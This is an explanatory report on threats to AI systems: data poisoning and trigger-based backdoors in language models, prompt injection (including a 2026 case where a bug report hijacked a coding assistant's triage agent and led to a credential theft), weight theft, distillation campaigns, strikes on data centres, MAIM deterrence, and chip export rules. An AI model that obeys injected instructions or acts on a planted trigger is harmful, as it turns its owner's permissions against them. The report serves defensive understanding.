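Poison does nothing until it gets into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a malicious comment on a random web page would do so. They found places for comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of comments on such pages survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of one open training dataset. The overall chance is

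0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Software could automate this, but Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, where spam protections might block many of the attempts.

Researchers also tested whether poisoned comments could make a model favour one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference by 19 percentage points, but the increase fell to 2.6 points after the model was trained to follow instructions. A general bias may fade where a backdoor with a trigger persists, though the studies of these two attacks used different models and measures.

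Some people already poison data openly, in protest at AI companies that collect their work. One service, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors for websites to feed to AI companies' data collectors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents in a sample from the service. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it is correct. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's text passed, depending on the filters, and the strictest set also rejected nearly all genuine technical documentation.

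Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 different documents from Poison Fountain and two similar tools in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain. They did not measure whether any of these documents had damaged a model. No major developer appears to have confirmed a backdoor planted through public web data, and developers' private filters may be better than the public ones. An insider working for a rival state could bypass the filters.

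Checking a dataset on its own can also miss the danger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, a model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The contrast with the clean lists seems to tie the behaviour to the name.

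This technique requires the two models to share an origin, but Clarke and colleagues found similar effects in experiments without that condition. Adding clean data sometimes helps. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), it could weaken a different poisoning attack if the defender had enough trusted data. But a developer can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison, and has to test the finished model as well as each dataset used to train it.

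### Prompt injection

An attacker can also misuse a model without changing it. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of tokens, and has no fully reliable way to keep them apart. If a web page, email or bug report contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may follow it. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. A chatbot may only give a strange answer, but an agent can act on the order with all the permissions its owner has given it.

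A case from February 2026 shows how hijacking an AI agent can lead to a software supply-chain attack. Cline, a popular AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could submit to its public code repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a bug report could take control of this agent, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing Cline. Cline removed the agent after Khan published his findings on 9 February. But on 17 February somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version, which installed the agent OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. That version was downloaded around 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. OpenClaw is not itself malware, but an attacker could have installed malware the same way.

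Cline also moved to short-lived publishing credentials. Its experience suggests that companies should not let an agent read text from strangers in an environment that holds valuable secrets. This restriction rules out some of the most convenient uses of agents.

The main defence is to limit the agent's permissions. A company can run the agent in a sealed-off environment, allow only listed commands, or require a person to approve risky ones. Hu and colleagues also recommend such measures against poisoned models, because these measures work whatever the trigger is. An attacker can also combine the two attacks by planting a backdoor and then putting its trigger on a web page that the agent will read.

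An agent needs some permissions to be useful, and an attacker can misuse them. An agent that handles email has to read messages and send replies, which is enough to leak a secret. Requiring human approval helps only if the reviewer notices the problem, and a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands a day will probably stop reading them closely.

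## What happens when a model is stolen or copied?

Theft and copying mainly harm a model's developer, who paid to build it and now has a rival with something similar, whereas floods and tampering harm the model's users. A thief can break in and take the model weights, which amount to the model itself. A competitor can also create an imitation through distillation, which involves asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers.

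### What each method requires and yields

To steal weights, an intruder has to break into the systems of the developer or its cloud partner, or recruit an employee with access, and then move a very large file out undetected. A thief with enough accelerators can then run the model immediately, with all its abilities, and can train away its safeguards. The weights also make it easier to design resource-exhaustion attacks on the original. But the thief gets only one version of the model, without the training data or the know-how to build its successor.

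Someone can copy a model through distillation without breaking into any systems. They need accounts, money to pay for the model's answers, and a model of their own to train. They send prompts to the stronger model, save the answers, and adjust their own model's weights until it is more likely to give similar answers. They can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts at a task, then use the grades to train the weaker one. The weaker model will imitate the stronger one most closely in the areas the prompts covered.

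A developer can keep serving customers after its model is stolen, because copying a file doesn't change the original. Distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, need the service to stay up because they are using it. Their requests take up some capacity, but they spread those requests over many accounts to look like ordinary customers.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

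The usual scale for rating how well a developer protects its model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
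|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

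Nevo, Lahav and colleagues thought that no developer could reach level 5 in 2024, and that getting there would require help from national security agencies.

One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Developers of closed models mostly keep the size of their models secret, but some open-weight models give a sense of scale. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy a model of that size in about six hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but would need almost 26 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the developer far more time to notice. The limit also slows down employees who need to move a model for legitimate reasons.

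Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It designed these protections against capable attackers without state backing, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company. This level of protection corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. Developers publish few details of their defences, so outsiders can't tell precisely where those defences now fall on RAND's scale.

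On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and alignment means making a model's behaviour match its developer's intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay is due to the risk of theft. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

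### The campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the intermediate steps that users don't normally see. The activity began at a low level in early July. CyberScoop reports that on 24 and 25 July the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user, so a limit on each account's requests would probably have missed them. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

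Developers hide the reasoning because it is especially useful for training a rival model. But the model may need its earlier reasoning later in a conversation, so the developer gives the user an encrypted copy to send back with the next message. The operators took this encrypted text into a new conversation and got the model to write it out in plain language. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that allowed this and warned that other companies' models have the same weakness.

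OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and said it was unsure whether all the activity was related. It told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked MiniMax to its campaign partly by comparing the timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model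 within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest was by Alibaba, which Anthropic had already accused in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gives a figure of 151 million exchanges for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

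| Developer | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
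| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

These counts are not a good measure of how much each company learned. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and saved at least some of the answers for training.

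If Anthropic is right about this, those customers also lost control of their data, some of which went to an American company. That data included a request from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who thought they were asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. It also included a request sent to DeepSeek that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

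Anthropic hasn't published the raw records, so outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the same trick with hidden reasoning and link it to Moonshot. That makes the accusation more believable, but their reports are not fully independent, because American developers share information about these campaigns.

A company can also buy records of exchanges with a model without opening an account. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so resellers known as "transfer stations" pass requests to Claude for people there. Uren (2026) explains in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that their customers include students, professors and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers.

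### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and said the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

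The advisory offers little evidence for so strong a claim, and part of its account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out before August 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of its models, or the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, were available in time.

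In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Fable had been available before the US government restricted it on 12 June, and it only returned on 1 July. Moonshot could also have trained K3 on Fable's answers at a late stage, when a model already has its general knowledge. Still, a few weeks is very little time to train a model of K3's size, so most of the work probably came before anyone at Moonshot could have used Fable.

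Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, also denied that K3 was a copy. He credited Moonshot's own technical innovations, including a training method that he said gets the results of 40 trillion tokens of data from 20 trillion. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised the release of K3 but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance, 李 reports, and this carries some weight coming from a competitor. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence. China rejected the accusation too, saying its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). All these replies came before Anthropic's September report, so they don't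 address its claim that Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude.

If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 20 trillion in Huang's example. A model can't get most of its knowledge of the world from so little text. But developers use such material mainly in the later stages of training, where a small amount can greatly improve reasoning or the ability to use tools. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

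This evidence suggests that distillation saved Chinese developers time and money, particularly on coding and agents, but did not replace their own research. Nobody outside these companies can say how much it saved, because measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. The size of the savings also affects the argument about American chip limits, because Anthropic claims that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

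### Attack, breach of contract or ordinary competition?

Anthropic calls these campaigns attacks, and the American agencies call them malicious. OpenAI's description of its own case sounds more like a breach of contract. The operators violated OpenAI's terms of service but did not break its encryption or get into a database.

One can also argue that distillation is ordinary competition. Companies in most industries buy their rivals' products and study them, and AI developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American developers trained their models on a great deal of writing without asking the writers, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Copyright gives these developers little protection against copying, because a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work created by AI alone cannot be copyrighted.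 The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

This defence works best for a company that pays for ordinary answers and trains on them. It doesn't cover the use of stolen credit cards and access keys that Anthropic describes, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers. Tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its developer hid also looks more like taking a trade secret than studying a product.

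The label may matter less than whether anyone can enforce the rules. An American company has little chance of making a developer in China honour its terms of service. Anthropic has suggested penalties for Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York. But Uren reports that in June 2026 the US government held off putting over 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

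### What the defences cost

Developers therefore rely mostly on their own defences, which also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often posed as them. OpenAI has also made it harder to sign up. These checks may do more to delay honest newcomers than to stop a well-funded copier. Resellers in China already produce fake identity documents, and when those fail, their agents travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person.

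Hiding a model's reasoning takes a useful feature away from everyone who uses it. Programmers can often correct their instructions by reading how the model reached a wrong answer, but with only a summary they have to guess what went wrong.

The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the copies turn out worse. A wrongly suspected customer would get poorer answers without knowing it, and might build them into a product.

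The surest defence is to keep a model from the public, though this also prevents most people from using it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not generally available. Strong safeguards can partly protect a public model. When Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, the safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up. It then turned to an older Claude model and to the best model of another American developer, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker.

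## Would states attack each other's AI data centres?

States attacked data centres in two wars in 2026. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March, and Ukraine struck several in Russia in October after Russia had hit Ukrainian ones. Neither Iran nor Ukraine said it was trying to stop an AI project. But under a much-discussed proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to stop a rival's AI projects even in peacetime, to keep it from building an AI system powerful enough to dominate them.

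### Amazon in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage in some places. Amazon designs each region to survive the loss of only one availability zone. Two of the three zones in its UAE region went down, as did one zone in Bahrain. The outages affected several large Emirati banks, the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, two payment companies and the data company Snowflake.

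After Amazon warned that recovery would be slow, a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took that whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that on 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

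*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. Amazon declined to discuss this. An Air Force contractor said that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

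No public evidence shows that the strikes interrupted a training run or took a major AI model offline. Some of Amazon's customers in the region probably ran AI software on the damaged servers, but the known victims are banks, apps and payment firms. The strikes may have had more effect on future AI projects. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles, and the project is reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

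### Yandex in Russia

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, a large cloud business and many everyday apps. Ukrainian drones hit its data centres in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and the Vladimir region on 11 October. The Sasovo and Vladimir centres shut down completely, and the Kaluga centre lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Ukraine later hit a Sberbank data centre in Balakovo and one in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte.

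Russians could not order taxis, make payments or read their email. The outages also led courts to postpone hearings and affected news sites, an airport and glucose monitors for people with diabetes. Users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food either.

Three strikes could do so much damage because Yandex had prepared to lose one site at a time. It regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five, as Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* explains. If all six carry equal loads, losing one adds 20% to the load on each remaining site, but losing three doubles that load. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud went into emergency mode, and the company advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

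The sites Ukraine hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. Most services were back by November, although full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data but permanently lost the rest, perhaps 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

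These strikes caused lasting disruption to Yandex's voice assistant, Alisa, and several AI chatbots, according to *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The effect on training is less clear. Yandex trains models on three supercomputers. All three were in the data centres that Ukraine hit, and Yandex has since moved them. The move suggests that much of the hardware survived, but it must have interrupted any training under way. The machines use Nvidia A100 chips, an American design from 2020 that Russia can't easily replace.

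The Fortune article's title quotes Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations agrees that the strikes will probably set Russian AI back, but he expects almost no effect on the global race because Russia is already, by one estimate, three to five years behind the United States and China. Martin's view seems better supported, since nobody has shown that Yandex lost or abandoned a model.

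*Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* (Martindale, 2026) reports that any fall in Russian bot traffic after the strikes was smaller than the first reports suggested. Cybersecurity experts had said on X that the traffic was down to 49% of its usual level, and President Zelensky had credited the strikes with reducing hatred on social media. A fall in bot traffic would in any case be weak evidence about Russia's ability to develop AI.

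### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. It also argues that if every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

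The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. States begin with espionage to learn what a rival is building. They can then covertly degrade its training. For example, an insider or hacker might tamper with the data, the weights or the training software so that the finished model performs worse than it should and its developers don't know why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then physical strikes, which the three thought would probably be unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, a state threatens targets that have nothing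 to do with AI.

MAIM rests on four premises, all of which critics have disputed: a rival's lead threatens a state's survival, the state can see the rival's project, it can sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage deters the rival without causing a war.

### Would a rival's lead threaten a state's survival?

The case for this premise is mainly military. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including missile defences good enough to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Those rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would use its AI peacefully. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research to build their successors.

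Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the proposal, doubt that one state could get so far ahead, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion, in which AI improves AI, could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Nobody has seen this happen, so the question remains open. But a government could fear it without proof, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that AI could greatly speed up AI research.

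Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, also question whether governments would have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. This is convincing for spying and cyberattacks, but a head of government would have to decide whether to physically strike a nuclear-armed state's data centre, and routine spying is little evidence of what that person would decide.

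### Can rivals see the project?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will often misjudge each other's progress. Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms also matter and leave few visible signs. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because the company had needed much less hardware than its American competitors.

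Arnold gives three further reasons for doubt. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. The United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories building advanced models, some spread over several sites. And spying is itself provocative, because an agent who can check how far a project has got can usually steal from it as well.

False alarms and missed threats could both be disastrous. If China bought a large stock of chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake the purchase for a superintelligence project and sabotage it. If American spies missed a new type of model, the United States might not respond. Fear of missing a threat would push both sides to act early, and each would know that the other felt the same pressure.

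Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say it applies to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger through talks, data-centre inspections and technology that verifies where chips are.

Arnold's objection still largely holds after this reply. Poor visibility may be just as dangerous without MAIM, but MAIM needs good visibility to work, and the inspections that would provide it require rivals to cooperate. DeepSeek is a weaker example than it seems, because a more efficient method still benefits from more hardware, and the largest projects will probably still need huge buildings. But a satellite photograph of a building doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' requests.

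Espionage could fill some of these gaps. RAND thought in 2024 that the leading intelligence agencies could steal a developer's weights, and an agency able to do that could probably also learn what the developer was training. This helps MAIM only while developers' security stays poor.

### Can rivals sabotage it?

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and money that its developer would rather spend on competing.

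The 2026 strikes support this premise. In four days, Ukraine shut down two of Yandex's six data centres and badly damaged a third. A drone with a fairly small explosive charge can do lasting harm to servers and cooling equipment.

Wrecking a data centre doesn't destroy a model, however. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and if they keep a copy elsewhere they can continue from it on other hardware. The attack then causes a delay, and how long it lasts depends on how quickly the victim can find more accelerators. Yandex would struggle to replace its chips. A large American developer could rent from several cloud companies, though probably not at full scale while capacity is so scarce.

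Developers could also spread their work over many sites. Arnold notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI-assisted verification to deal with dispersed projects in the far future, but objects that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Accelerators that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and spreading them over long distances slows this down. For now, this probably keeps the largest projects concentrated enough to attack.

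Covert sabotage is harder to assess. Making a whole large model worse without its developer noticing is a different task from planting a simple backdoor in a small one, and developers who run small tests before a big training run might catch the sabotage. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning, because a developer whose model disappoints will first suspect its own engineering, and a government can't be deterred by an attack it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur, which is true, but the victim still has to believe that sabotage is happening or likely.

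### Would the threat prevent a race or start a war?

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it gave it up or suffered a successful attack, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid one. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage wouldn't harm a determined state enough to stop it.

Some simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a project costs $100 billion, its government values success at $10 trillion, and rivals would ruin it with probability p. Ignoring other costs, the government should go ahead as long as

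(1 − p) × $10 trillion > $100 billion,

which is true whenever p is below 99%. Sabotage alone would therefore have to be almost certain to work. A government might also hold back for fear of war, but then the threat of war is doing the deterring, and MAIM is supposed to make war less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats of sabotage would be useful even against a state that continued its AI project. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous research methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing a project achieves much less than deterring it.

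A better answer to RAND is that a state that stops under MAIM gains confidence that its rival has stopped too, a benefit the arithmetic above leaves out. But the state would need a reliable way to check on its rival, so this answer depends on solving Arnold's problem first.

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red lines, the thresholds that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one: a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this process might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Their argument works only if the process is fast enough to turn a small lead into dominance but slow enough for a rival to notice and act. It might work if the process took a year, but not if it took three weeks.

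They add that deterrence often works without exact thresholds. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested that limit. The comparison is imperfect because everyone can see when a power grid fails, while the change from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them is gradual and happens inside a company. A vague threshold is much riskier when the two sides can't agree on whether someone has crossed it.

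Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM is weaker than nuclear deterrence because a victim may not know who attacked it and retaliation is less reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply persuasively that MAIM is a plan to disable a project in advance, so it doesn't require the saboteur to survive an attack or identify an attacker.

But the victim could still retaliate. Rehman and his colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider such threats self-defence against a state seeking total power. They expect other governments to come to agree, but a government that has just lost a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars is unlikely to do so.

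Hendrycks and Khoja also compared MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and Iran was firing drones at American companies' data centres. The war had more than one cause, but the comparison is no longer evidence that a state can keep disrupting a rival's most important project without a wider conflict.

### MAIM after the strikes of 2026

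The strikes are much better evidence that states can hit data centres than that threatening to hit them keeps the peace. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were all already at war, so they risked little by adding another kind of target. A US strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in the United States, could start a war between nuclear powers.

The motives also differed from those MAIM assumes. Iran wanted to punish a supplier of the American military, and Ukraine wanted to answer Russian attacks. Both hit ordinary cloud services along with any AI work at the same sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, but neither Iran nor Ukraine seems to have tried to do so.

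Still, an attack on a large commercial data centre is now plausible. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the March strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the biggest cloud providers. In October, Ukraine and Russia were both hitting data centres, and Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. Iran made that threat to influence a war, not to restrain AI research, but companies planning to build in the Gulf have to take it into account.

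In peacetime, rivals are much more likely to use the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, such as espionage and covert cyberattacks, than the higher ones. Both are deniable and usually kill nobody, and states already use them against each other. Their deniability would also make peacetime sabotage hard to recognise, so the lack of a confirmed case against an AI project doesn't show that none has occurred.

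### Protecting data centres

Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says data centres are vulnerable because of their size, fixed locations and closely connected systems. Damage to the cooling or power supply alone can stop the servers. Owners can try to make a data centre harder to hit, or plan for its loss.

Companies that want to build somewhere safer have limited options, because few places offer enough land, electricity and network connections. The Gulf has attracted AI projects, but it is likely to stay dangerous after the war with Iran ends, and the cost of insuring data centres there has risen. Martin thinks neither Amazon nor its competitors can honestly assure customers that such disruption won't happen again.

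Air defence can protect a few important sites, but a country has a limited number of interceptors, and those guarding a data centre can't also guard a power station or a city. Russia has too few systems to cover its large territory. Air defences near Yandex's sites failed to stop the drones, for reasons that were still unclear two weeks later.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Soil and concrete would stop small drones, but building underground would be slower and more expensive. Some cooling equipment would also have to stay on the surface, where an attacker could target it.

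Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has opened new availability zones in secret locations. Secrecy costs little at first, but it is hard to keep for a large AI data centre, which needs a large power connection and hundreds of workers. Customers also can't check for themselves whether a secret site is far enough from the provider's other sites.

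Spare capacity works wherever the attack comes from, but it is expensive. Six equal sites that share 100 units of work need 120 units of capacity to survive the loss of any one site, and 200 to survive the loss of three. A company preparing for what happened to Yandex would therefore have to buy two thirds more hardware than one preparing for an ordinary accident. AI developers can reduce the cost by protecting inference first, since training can pause for a few weeks without cutting off any users.

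Backups are far cheaper. Yandex blamed its permanent data losses partly on customers not having backups, and now turns them on by default. A model with trillions of parameters fits on a few ordinary storage drives, so a developer can easily keep a copy of its weights on another continent. But every extra copy gives a thief another target, and a copy is useful only if the developer can find accelerators to run it. Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks by keeping important data in allied European countries. Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia, so the data stayed within range of Ukrainian drones.

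MAIM would make some of these protections controversial. Its proponents want data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The owner of a data centre in the Gulf has good reason to put it under concrete after what happened to Amazon, but China or the United States could not easily tell whether the concrete was meant to stop Iranian drones or protect a bid for superintelligence.

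## How do governments decide who may buy or rent AI chips?

A government can hold back a rival's AI projects by keeping the rival from getting chips. The United States has gone furthest in doing this. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and American export controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need a licence from Washington even if it never enters the United States.

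The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to, where the buyer has its headquarters and, in some cases, what the buyer will do with it. If a licence is needed, officials assess the application under a review policy. A "presumption of denial" means they will almost always refuse, while "case-by-case review" means they consider each application on its merits but can still refuse.

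### Measuring a chip's performance

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

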